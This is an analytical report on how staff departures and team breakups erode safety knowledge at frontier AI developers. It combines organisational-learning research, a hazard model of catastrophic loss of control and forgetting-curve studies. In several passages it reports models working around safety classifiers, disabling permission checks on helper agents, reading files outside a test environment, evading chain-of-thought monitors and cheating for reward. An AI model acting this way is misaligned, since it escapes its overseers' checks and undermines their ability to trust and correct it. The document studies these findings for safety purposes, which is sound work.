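# Staff departures, reorganisations and the loss of safety knowledge at frontier AI developers

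## Safety knowledge at an AI developer and where it is held

An AI developer's safety knowledge is what it knows about how its models fail and how to detect, prevent or contain those failures. This report covers frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers employ safety staff to study and test each new leading model before and after its release. A model generation is one round of training, testing and releasing such a model, and a developer now completes more than one a year.

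Staff learn a good deal from each generation of models, but the developer may not still have those lessons when the next one starts, because researchers often move between these companies. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described research programmes as dependent on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams, all of which frequent departures disrupt. Some arguments about AI risk nonetheless rest on the assumption that safety learning compounds, with each lesson lasting and making later ones quicker to learn. Judging whether developers accumulate safety knowledge or lose it requires some idea of what that knowledge consists of and where it is held.

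### What safety staff do in one model generation

Safety work starts during training. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to behave in a particular way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), describes this second stage as training towards the values in a written constitution. Staff who do this work learn which data and rewards produce which behaviour, including bad behaviour. Anthropic's staff also review the training environments for cases where the model lied or cheated to earn its reward.

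Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Staff learn from such tests how dangerous the model is. They also learn how far to trust the tests, which is almost as useful.

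In red-teaming, staff and outside testers attack the model as a hostile user would. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the company checks the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (regression testing) and runs automated attackers to look for new weaknesses.

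Monitoring a model in use can reveal faults that tests missed. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers (filters that block harmful exchanges) and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a test suite with a few thousand items could easily miss them.

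Safety staff also advise on release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI had thought its Astra model might reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability. After further evidence and evaluations, OpenAI believed that it did, which meant stronger safeguards during development and before release. Anthropic likewise drew on its test results when it chose the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. People who take part in these decisions learn what evidence settles an argument and how much margin for error to leave.

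Developers apply some of this learning directly to the next generation of models. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, Fable 5. Reusing them is a sensible way to save work if somebody still knows why they were adequate for Fable 5 and can tell whether they are adequate for Fable 5.1 too.

### Institutional, tacit and codified knowledge

Institutional knowledge is knowledge that an organisation can still use after the people who produced it have left. This follows *Organizational learning research* (Argote, 2011), which holds that an organisation has learned something only if other members could access it even if the person who first learned it left. Archivists use the similar term "institutional memory" differently. The Society of American Archivists' entry for *institutional memory* covers what employees personally recall, especially the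 stories behind decisions and procedures, and generally means unrecorded knowledge. Its entry for *corporate memory* also includes records. A company could therefore lose its institutional memory, in the archivists' sense, when employees resign. Argote's stricter sense excludes knowledge that leaves with its holder, and it is the sense that matters for whether lessons carry forward.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. An evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that a model failed a task because of confusing instructions rather than a lack of ability, yet be unable to state a rule for telling the two apart. But a lot of tacit knowledge goes unwritten for more ordinary reasons. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to help colleagues share know-how, lists several from earlier research: employees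 do not know who might benefit from what they know, nothing prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to put it into words. Time and a template would help with these problems. A newcomer can probably learn the evaluator's feel for transcripts only by working alongside the evaluator for a while.

Codification means turning what people know into documents, code, tests or procedures. Software teams have standard forms for this. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) lists post-mortem databases (accounts of what went wrong in past incidents), records of design decisions, and runbooks (step-by-step operating instructions). Even so, some knowledge usually goes unrecorded. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the reasons behind a system's design are held more in people's heads than in its code, and turnover in software engineering is rapid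 enough that they are steadily lost.

A good archive does not guarantee better work either. Argote describes two studies of company document systems with opposite results. One found that using the documents generally improved performance, especially for people who had no other source of information and whose products did not go out of date quickly. The other found that using them made performance worse, especially for experienced teams and teams in competitive environments. Neither study concerned AI, but a frontier safety team works in a fiercely competitive business on a product that its employer replaces within months, so the conditions under which documents help most are largely missing.

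### The places where knowledge sits

Work on this subject usually starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. They defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that can bear on its present decisions (quoted in Quotewise's *James P. Walsh*), and sorted this information by where it is held. *Considering an Organization's Memory*, by Ackerman and Halverson, lists the components as people, culture, procedures, structures and archives. It also criticises Walsh and Ungson for citing no empirical studies and for leaving out, presumably by oversight, an organisation's own files and databases. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, by Anderson and Sun (2010), reported that more than 300 articles had cited the 1991 article, and catalogued how later work had used and criticised it.

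Argote's list is closer to things one could go and look at: tools, routines, social networks, and a group's knowledge of who knows what. Argote and Fahrenkopf (2016), in *Knowledge transfer in organizations*, work with a similar scheme of members, tasks, tools and networks. For a frontier developer, the two traditions together suggest seven places:

- Individual staff, with their skills and recollections.
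- Documents, such as system cards, threat models, incident reports and meeting notes.
- Test suites and code, including the programs that run a test and score the answers.
- Routines, meaning the steps that every release goes through, whoever happens to carry them out.
- A team's shared sense of who knows what.
- Outside partners, such as contracted testers and government institutes.
- Trained models, whose behaviour reflects what staff learned about training them.

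Staff departures affect routines and the knowledge of who knows what very differently, though the two are easy to confuse because both develop as people work together. Researchers call a group's knowledge of who knows what a transactive memory system, and Argote and Ren (2012) explain in *Transactive Memory Systems* how it builds up. Members learn who is good at each subject and send that person questions and new information about it. That person becomes more of a specialist, and everyone else can stop trying to remember the subject. The group ends up knowing far more than any one member, but the system depends on those particular members, so turnover damages it. Routines specify steps, not the people who carry them out, so organisations that rely on routines suffer less when staff change.

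The same specialisation can make an expert less useful elsewhere. Argote and Ren imagine a market research team in which one member writes the survey questions and another handles sampling. The question-writer moves to a new team and finds that her colleagues had assumed she would do the sampling too. She is less effective there, although she knows as much as before. Argote and Ren also cite a simulation in which knowing who knows what was more useful when problems changed and old knowledge went out of date than when problems were stable. If that holds outside the simulation, safety teams probably depend on knowing who knows what more than most teams do.

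Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone helpline that answered personnel questions for a large Silicon Valley company. In the opening exchanges of one call about an eye-care benefit, the agent drew on several stores of information, including three software systems, the telephone system, a scrap of paper and her own short-term memory. Nearly all her mental effort went into knowing which store to consult next rather than processing the information. This is one call at one helpline, and the work was far more repetitive than AI safety research, but it suggests why an organisation can keep all its files and still struggle once the person who knew what they were for has left.

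Outside partners hold knowledge that a developer's own staff may not have. Anthropic considered input from external testers in its launch decision for Mythos 5.1, and one of these testers saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. How much a partner can learn depends on what the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time.

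Trained models have no exact counterpart in the 1991 scheme. The nearest idea is in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, which recommends embedding lessons in work processes or a product's architecture so that employees have less to remember. When OpenAI trains Astra to resist jailbreaks, the lesson takes effect in every conversation without staff having to apply it. But staff cannot read the lesson out of the model as they would from a document, and a model trained from scratch has it only if somebody repeats the training. Anthropic's training data includes synthetic data from other models, which could also pass on some of what those models learned, but it is unclear how much safety-relevant behaviour is transferred this way.

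### One evaluation, followed through

In an evaluation of whether a model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work, for example, one person chooses the threat to test for and writes or borrows the questions, and another builds the scoring program. The team agrees on a threshold, the score at which the company should become concerned. Staff then run the model and try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. They debate what the result means before passing a conclusion to whoever decides on release.

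Much of what is needed to repeat a safety test survives as code. The questions, the scoring rules and the program that runs them remain when staff leave, and anyone with access can run the test again. Repeating it properly takes somewhat more information, which can also be kept in a file. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to report each score with its metric and prompt configuration.

A fuller inventory comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who drew up a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations after consulting 23 experts. Their checklist includes:

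- what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active during the test;
- the elicitation techniques;
- how human beings perform on the same questions;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment;
- any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

McCaslin and colleagues found that published model reports frequently omit basic details of method. One of their examples is ProtocolQA, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI changed its questions from multiple choice to open-ended for the o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation. They also describe evaluation teams as working under intense time pressure, and gaps in published reports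 show which details people drop when they are in a hurry, although the company's private files may be more complete.

The reason for an evaluation's threshold is one of the easier things to lose, because the code runs without it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers justify why a given level of capability makes the threat more likely, and set the threshold while designing the test, before there are results to argue over. A later team that inherits only the number cannot tell whether a new model scoring just above it poses a serious risk or has only passed a cautious guess, and will struggle to argue against a colleague who wants to raise the threshold.

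Test code also doesn't show which results the team distrusted. In one of Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5.1, the model ran simulated influence campaigns, and a variant without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it no longer separated strong models) and its targets were simulated people. Somebody who reran the code would see only a score in the worrying range. In this case Anthropic published its reasons, so others can still find them after the people who made the judgement leave.

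Staff also know how hard they tried to get the model to perform well. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right way to ask, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a report often cannot tell which. The repository may well contain the prompt the team finally used, but it may lack the approaches they tried and dropped, or their suspicion that another week of work would have raised the score.

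Staff could record all of this in documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to document the capability, method and results of each evaluation. A file with all three could still lack the argument for the threshold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for bringing together published evaluation records, explicitly warns that complete documentation is not evidence of a rigorous test. The scheme also does not judge whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on the context.

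In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to be enough evidence that its writers understood the system. Haste and AI-generated text weaken that inference, because a developer may now produce a coherent document without anyone having thought the argument through. Barrett and colleagues argue this from the nature of the work and do not measure how often it happens at developers.

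The remaining places hold less of the knowledge about the evaluation. A routine can ensure that the test is run, as at OpenAI, where a model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. But people can follow a routine long after they have forgotten its purpose. Team members know who knows what, so they can tell a newcomer which biologist wrote the hard questions and which grader tends to be lenient. An outside tester may remember doubts that the developer's own staff have forgotten, but only about the versions it had access to. If the result led to more safety training, the model itself refuses certain requests, but it contains no record of the test that prompted the change.

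### Four ways to lose knowledge

Knowledge is lost most visibly when the person who holds it leaves. Their documents and code remain, but the developer loses their feel for transcripts and the unrecorded reason for the threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) claims more generally that frontier organisations lose significant operational understanding even as they absorb new talent. How much is lost depends on how much the person had already written down or taught to others, so a count of departures is at best a rough guide.

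A developer can also lose safety knowledge without anyone resigning, by breaking up the group whose members combined it. OpenAI has dissolved safety teams and moved some of their members to other work inside the company. Staff turnover figures would not show this kind of loss, because the biologist, the engineer who built the scoring program and the person who knew which results to doubt may all still work at the company, but in separate departments where they no longer routinely consult each other.

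A developer can also retain safety knowledge without using it. The people deciding on a release may not look for a relevant memo or consult its author, even when the author still works there. Sometimes the cause is disorganisation. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) describes a national space research centre where records of past failures were scattered across several platforms and developers often overlooked them. In other cases, managers know what the safety staff think but have different priorities. Better record-keeping would help with disorganisation but would do very little to resolve a difference in priorities.

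Finally, a lesson learned from older models may not be true of new ones. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there, and in some tests it evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its own extended thinking, and called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

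The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of Astra's system card on 22 September 2026 that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations since the release. It added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who compares Astra with its successor will need to check which version of each test produced the results.

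## The claim that safety learning compounds, written as a model

OpenAI justifies releasing its models partly by what it learns from them, as it explained in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could practise for the leap only by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities warranted, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls iterative deployment.

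In July 2026 OpenAI described a case where this seems to have worked. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, the company paused internal use and turned the failures into tests. OpenAI reported that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, but it was judging its own work. The lesson also only had to reach a repaired version of the same system. Carrying it over to a successor model, perhaps with different staff, is harder.

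According to the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. Amodei also thinks that slowing capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two to work. The delay would be worthwhile if developers keep what they learn during it.

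### Persistence, accumulation and acceleration

These statements combine three separate claims. Persistence means that a lesson from one model generation is still available, and still true, in the next. Accumulation means that new lessons add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Acceleration means that earlier lessons make later ones quicker to learn. A team that keeps its jailbreak tests has persistence. If it adds to them each generation and the old tests still catch something, it also has accumulation. Learning compounds in the full sense only if there is acceleration too, meaning that the old tests help the team find new weaknesses faster.

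OpenAI hedges even on persistence, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. On acceleration, it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. For example, AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's output, and OpenAI used the reasoning abilities of its o1 model to improve that model's own alignment. OpenAI says this approach is "not yet proven" for AI much more intelligent than people.

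The document drew two different objections. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own safety history. He thought the document inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This objection concerns the burden of proof, and someone could share it while believing that safety lessons last.

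Zvi Mowshowitz argues against persistence in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but he expects abrupt changes between some models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He also thinks it quite likely that safety methods will fail just when new capabilities make failure far more dangerous, because those capabilities are a key cause of the failure.

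### Gan's model

Gan's model makes it possible to put numbers on this disagreement. A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

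dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here s is the share of compute the developer gives to safety research. The multiplier y(s) equals 1 at the usual share, which Gan sets at 5 percent, and σ is the yield, the amount of knowledge a month of research adds at that share.

Extra compute has diminishing returns for safety learning. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns some things by studying its deployed models, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. Moving all compute into safety research raises that share twentyfold but speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

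The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan's formula is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. The term k is the danger of each step up in capability, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Both h and k increase as models become more capable. Safety knowledge scales down the total danger.

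Gan defines S by the protection it gives, so S has no natural unit such as tests or papers. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. A developer that doubles its number of documents does not necessarily double S, and may not increase it at all.

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

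P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of a catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once.

The main scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a yield of 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research at the usual share adds about 1.03 to S. Gan calculates that this multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

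This version assumes that safety knowledge persists fully. Each month adds to S and nothing subtracts from it, so a lesson from the first month protects the last model as well as it protected the first. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, concludes that safety research that uses compute taken from customers should come early, relative to what customers get, partly because early knowledge protects more of what follows.

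The main scenario has no acceleration because the yield is constant. Gan also tries a yield that rises with capability, because stronger models may help with safety research. This differs slightly from earlier lessons speeding up later ones, since a developer that had forgotten everything would get the same benefit from a stronger model.

In the model, compute produces knowledge and staff do not appear. This is a reasonable simplification for Gan's purpose of studying rules about compute, but it leaves out the problem of departures and reorganisations.

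### Where the 0.086 comes from

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The 0.086 comes from the judgement of one group, the AI Futures Project, which published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation, in August 2026. The group put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. It thought the probability would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

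Gan derives a yield from those two numbers by first converting them to cumulative hazards. A 75 percent probability corresponds to 1.386, and 40 percent corresponds to 0.511. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share. The pause itself adds about 0.018 of hazard, so the knowledge gained during it must reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or by a factor of 0.356. A yield of 0.086 a month does that in a year.

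Treating the regime as a pause is Gan's own assumption, as Gan acknowledges. The result is also sensitive to the AI Futures Project's second number. If the group had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give a yield of about 0.037, less than half as much.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that other forecasters give probabilities much lower than 75 percent: 25 percent in one forecast of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also runs a case that starts at 25 percent and assumes that the regime cuts this to 10. The cumulative hazard falls in the same proportion as before, so the yield stays the same. The yield therefore depends on the fraction of the danger that people think a year of safety work removes, rather than on the starting probability, and that fraction is not based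 on any experiment.

The scenario also starts at a milestone more advanced than the models on which developers have gained most of their safety experience. The productivity of safety research on those models may have been higher or lower than 0.086 a month. I would use the number mainly to see how the parts of the argument fit together.

### When lessons carry over only in part

Gan tests persistence with a variant in which knowledge loses value as capability advances. The developer loses a fixed fraction of S for each unit of capability gained, at a rate that leaves half of the initial knowledge at the end of the period. Mowshowitz has a similar worry, but he expects the loss to be abrupt rather than gradual.

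The policy harmed most is one that Gan calls learn-then-replay. The developer devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the original schedule needs only an eighth of it instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for this policy to keep the hazard under a cap of about 5 percent a month.

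If knowledge keeps its full value, the policy works even when research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. If half the knowledge is lost along the way, research must be 1.07 times as productive, so the policy fails at the productivity Gan assumes. Gan concludes that learning first requires little sacrifice only when early knowledge protects later models.

A simpler policy is to pause for 12 months at the start and give the freed research compute to safety. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent if all the knowledge persists, and to about 31 percent if half of it fades. Imperfect transfer therefore weakens the case for this policy too, but the reduction is still large.

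Fading also affects when to pause, but delaying the pause helps appreciably only if later research is also more productive. If knowledge fades and the yield triples over the period, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2, and the probability falls to 27 percent rather than 30. A tripling yield alone does not change the best start date, and fading alone moves it by about two months for a negligible gain.

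Gan also compares other ways of using a year's delay, and some do worse. One is the hazard cap on its own, which slows development whenever the hazard reaches the limit. In the main scenario, the cap lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. If half the knowledge is lost, the cap raises the probability by 1.9 points, because a developer can wait under it for so long that the extra months of exposure outweigh the lower monthly hazard. Minimum compute shares for safety and customers still lower the probability by 47 points after the same loss, compared with 59 in the main scenario.

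These comparisons understate the direct harm of losing knowledge, because Gan rescales the underlying danger in each variant to keep the full-speed probability at 75 percent. That is sensible for comparing policies, but it means that a developer that loses half its knowledge starts out in no more danger than one that keeps all of it.

### Adding a monthly rate of forgetting

Gan's loss term describes lessons going out of date as models change, so this loss stops if capability stops advancing. But organisations also lose knowledge for reasons unrelated to capability, such as people leaving, teams breaking up and documents getting lost, and those losses continue during a pause.

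A small addition to Gan's equation captures this. Let δ be the depreciation rate, the fraction of safety knowledge that a developer loses each month. At the usual safety share,

dS/dt = 0.086 − δ × S

The first term is the knowledge that research adds, and the second is the knowledge the developer loses. Researchers have measured how fast knowledge depreciates in other industries, but the 5 percent a month used here is only an illustration and does not come from Gan.

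| Months of research | S, no forgetting | Hazard multiplier | S, forgetting 5% a month | Hazard multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 2.06 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 36 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 5.16 | 0.006 | 1.63 | 0.20 |
| No limit | Grows for ever | Approaches 0 | 1.72 | 0.18 |

After one year the difference is modest. A developer that forgets has cut its hazard to 46 percent of the unprotected level, compared with 36 percent for one that does not forget. After five years the gap is much larger, because the forgetful developer has almost stopped making progress. Its S cannot exceed 1.72. At that level it loses 5 percent of 1.72, or 0.086, each month. Its research adds the same amount, so its staff, however busy and capable, are only replacing what the organisation has lost.

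Forgetting also reduces the value of a pause. Suppose a developer pauses for a year at the start, with safety research at its usual share, and then takes 18 months to reach the final model. With no forgetting, the knowledge from the pause multiplies the final model's hazard by 0.36. With Gan's half transfer, the multiplier is 0.60. With 5 percent monthly forgetting, it is 0.73, because the developer forgets throughout the pause and the 18 months that follow. Anyone who argues for a pause because it gives safety research more time implicitly assumes that δ is small.

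A developer that retains no safety knowledge gets no protection from waiting. Gan shows in the paper on prizes that, without safety learning, an extra month at a given capability only adds exposure.

Sudden losses affect S differently from steady ones. A developer that has researched for a year without forgetting anything has an S of 1.03. If it then loses 30 percent of its knowledge at once, perhaps because a team has left, S falls by 0.31 to 0.72 and the hazard rises by about 36 percent. Relearning the lost part takes 3.6 months at the usual rate.

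The same percentage loss harms a developer more if it knows more. With an S of 3, losing 30 percent multiplies the hazard by about 2.5, and relearning takes 10.5 months. So a developer that relies heavily on accumulated knowledge to run dangerous models has more to fear from a bad reorganisation than one that is just starting out.

The 3.6 months could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the code and test results survive, new staff may relearn what was lost faster than their predecessors learned it. If the only people who understood the tests have gone, relearning may take longer. The hazard also stays higher in the meantime, and catching up later would not reverse a catastrophe that had already happened.

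### A limit on knowledge while the danger grows

A cap on S matters mainly because the unprotected hazard, meaning the hazard before safety knowledge reduces it, rises with capability. Once S stops growing and a developer's multiplier settles at 0.18, any further rise in the unprotected hazard raises the actual hazard in proportion. If the unprotected hazard stayed constant, the cap would matter little.

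Suppose the unprotected hazard doubles every year. A developer that forgets nothing adds enough to S each month to more than offset this, so its actual hazard keeps falling. A developer that forgets 5 percent a month also sees its hazard fall, but only for the first eight months. After that it adds to S too slowly, and by month 17 the hazard is back where it started. Eventually the hazard doubles every year, the same rate as with no safety team. Someone who looked at this developer after six months would see safety research outpacing the growth in the unprotected hazard.

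Doubling every year is slow compared with Gan's scenario, where the unprotected hazard rises more than a thousandfold in 18 months. When development runs at full speed, safety knowledge does not keep up even with no forgetting, and the actual hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. With 5 percent monthly forgetting, it would reach about 2.0. Persistence and accumulation are therefore not enough to make development safe, because safety research also has to be fast enough.

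To keep the final model under the monthly cap, a developer in the scenario needs an S of at least 4.05, enough to cut the hazard about 57-fold. With every chip on safety research, reaching that level takes 17.2 months if the developer forgets nothing and about 39 months if it forgets 5 percent a month. Gan's deadline allows 30 months. If forgetting exceeds about 5.8 percent a month, the developer never reaches 4.05, even with every chip on safety research. At the usual safety share, a developer that forgets 5 percent a month never reaches half the required S.

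The limit is the rate of learning divided by the rate of forgetting. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent raises the limit from 1.72 to about 2.8. Either doubling research productivity or halving the rate of forgetting raises it from 1.72 to 3.44. In the first year, doubling productivity helps much more, because there is not yet much to forget. Over many years the two have the same effect, and keeping good records and experienced staff may well be cheaper than doubling a research team's output.

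However, a single improvement only moves the limit. To hold the actual hazard steady while the unprotected hazard doubles every year, S must rise by 0.69 a year indefinitely. Without forgetting, a constant yield of 0.058 a month would be enough. With 5 percent forgetting, the developer has more to replace each year as S grows, so the yield must keep rising, reaching about 0.23 a month by the fifth year, which is 2.7 times Gan's figure.

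Acceleration could restore the optimistic view. Suppose each unit of safety knowledge adds an amount c to the monthly rate of learning, so that dS/dt = 0.086 + c × S − δ × S. If c is larger than δ, knowledge grows faster and faster, without limit. If c equals δ, the speed-up cancels the forgetting and S grows in a straight line, as in Gan's main scenario. If c is smaller than δ, S still has a limit even with acceleration, although a higher one. With c at 0.02 and δ at 0.05, S levels off at about 2.9.

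Stronger AI could also raise the yield directly, for instance through AI agents that do safety research. How much this helps depends on when it happens. When Gan lets the yield triple over the period, a developer at full speed ends up with only 37 percent more safety knowledge than in the main scenario, because it spends most of the 18 months with weaker models. It reaches the upper half of the capability range only in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

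## How fast organisations forget, and how much turnover explains

Since about 1990, economists and management researchers have estimated how fast organisations forget, mostly by studying factories, shipyards and shops. Their estimates range from roughly zero to about half of an organisation's experience lost each month, so the 5 percent in the previous section's example is well within the range. The cause has been harder to establish. Most of the studies could not confirm that it was people leaving, the obvious explanation, and in one car plant a whole new shift of workers made almost no difference.

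### Estimating a rate of forgetting

Work on forgetting grew out of the learning curve. As Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of 20 percent each time the total doubled. The usual formula is

L = A × E^θ

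where L is the hours of labour that one aircraft takes, A is a constant, and E is experience, meaning the number built so far. The exponent θ is negative and sets the speed of learning. If it is −0.32, doubling E multiplies the hours by 0.8.

In this formula experience can only grow, an assumption that Argote questions in *Organizational Forgetting* (2013). In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had already replaced the running total with a stock that shrinks, as in the previous section's model:

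E(this month) = λ × E(last month) + q(last month)

Here q is output and λ is the fraction of experience that survives a month, so 1 − λ is the depreciation rate. If λ is 1, this is the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0.75, each ship's contribution to the stock of experience shrinks by a quarter every month, and about 3 percent of it remains after a year. At that rate, the experience of a yard that finishes ten ships a month would level off at 40 ships' worth, compared with 250 if λ were 0.96.

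Researchers don't observe λ directly, so they regress output per worker (or its inverse, hours per unit) on the shrinking stock and look for the value of λ that fits best. This works only if output is uneven. Benkard points out that if a factory's production is steady, a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting could fit the data as well as a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. The sign of forgetting is that each unit takes more labour after output has dropped for a while than it did before.

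Many other things can produce the same sign. The factory may have switched to a harder product, stopped buying new equipment or lost economies of scale. Causation can also run backwards, because a firm having a bad year for some unrelated reason may raise its prices and sell less. Benkard deals with this by using only the changes in output that world GDP, oil prices and similar outside factors can predict, since these affect demand for airliners but not how well Lockheed's workers build them.

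The learning half of the formula also has problems. *Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010), a review of the field, concludes that prolonged productivity growth usually involves more than passive learning. If some of that growth comes from investment, a lack of investment may explain some apparent forgetting. The choice of curve can also affect the result. *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, a dissertation, reports that a curve based on cumulative averages shows statistically significant learning even in random data.

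### Ships, airliners, pizzas and cars

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the formula to Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced to a standard design during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes the economic-complexity researcher César Hidalgo, who summarises their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard would keep between 3 and 14 percent of its experience after a year. Argote and her colleagues also tested whether hiring and firing explained changes in productivity, and found no significant effect.

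Peter Thompson then went back to the wartime records in the US National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), he found that estimates of learning changed once he included the yards' capital investment, and that part of the yards' productivity gain came at the expense of quality. An earlier version (Thompson, 1997) measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, which endangered the crew's lives. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with capital, while ship quality fell.

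Estimates of forgetting shrank in much the same way. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) controlled for the mix of ships each yard was building and tried other forms of the learning curve. Its estimates were much lower than the 1990 ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives them as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave roughly half to 70 percent of the knowledge after a year. Thompson also examined whether forgetting was related to labour turnover, but later researchers still describe the evidence on this as mixed. There is little reason to keep using the 25 percent figure, as people still do, because Thompson had richer data on the same ships.

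Benkard's L-1011 study is probably the best evidence that organisations forget. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 a year as demand for air travel rose and fell. Labour per plane fell to 226,000 hours at the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had needed, then rose again to a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but not the whole production run. Changing the model to let experience fade removed more than three quarters of its squared error. In Benkard's preferred version, Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience a month (λ = 0.96) and kept 61 percent over a year.

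Benkard tried several other explanations for the rise:

- A strike in late 1977 came when production was already very low, so it hardly affected the schedule, and variables for it explained nothing.
- Keeping idle workers on the payroll would have made hours per plane peak when output was lowest. They peaked when output was high.
- Higher wages and material prices, and the cost of speeding up or slowing down the line, had no significant effect once the model included forgetting.
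- Building two models at once was a stronger rival. Lockheed introduced a shorter version, the L-1011-500, in 1978, and a regression that simply assumed higher costs from then on fitted nearly as well. But it missed the start of the rise, and it could not explain why the new version became steadily harder to build for about two years while the range of products stayed the same.

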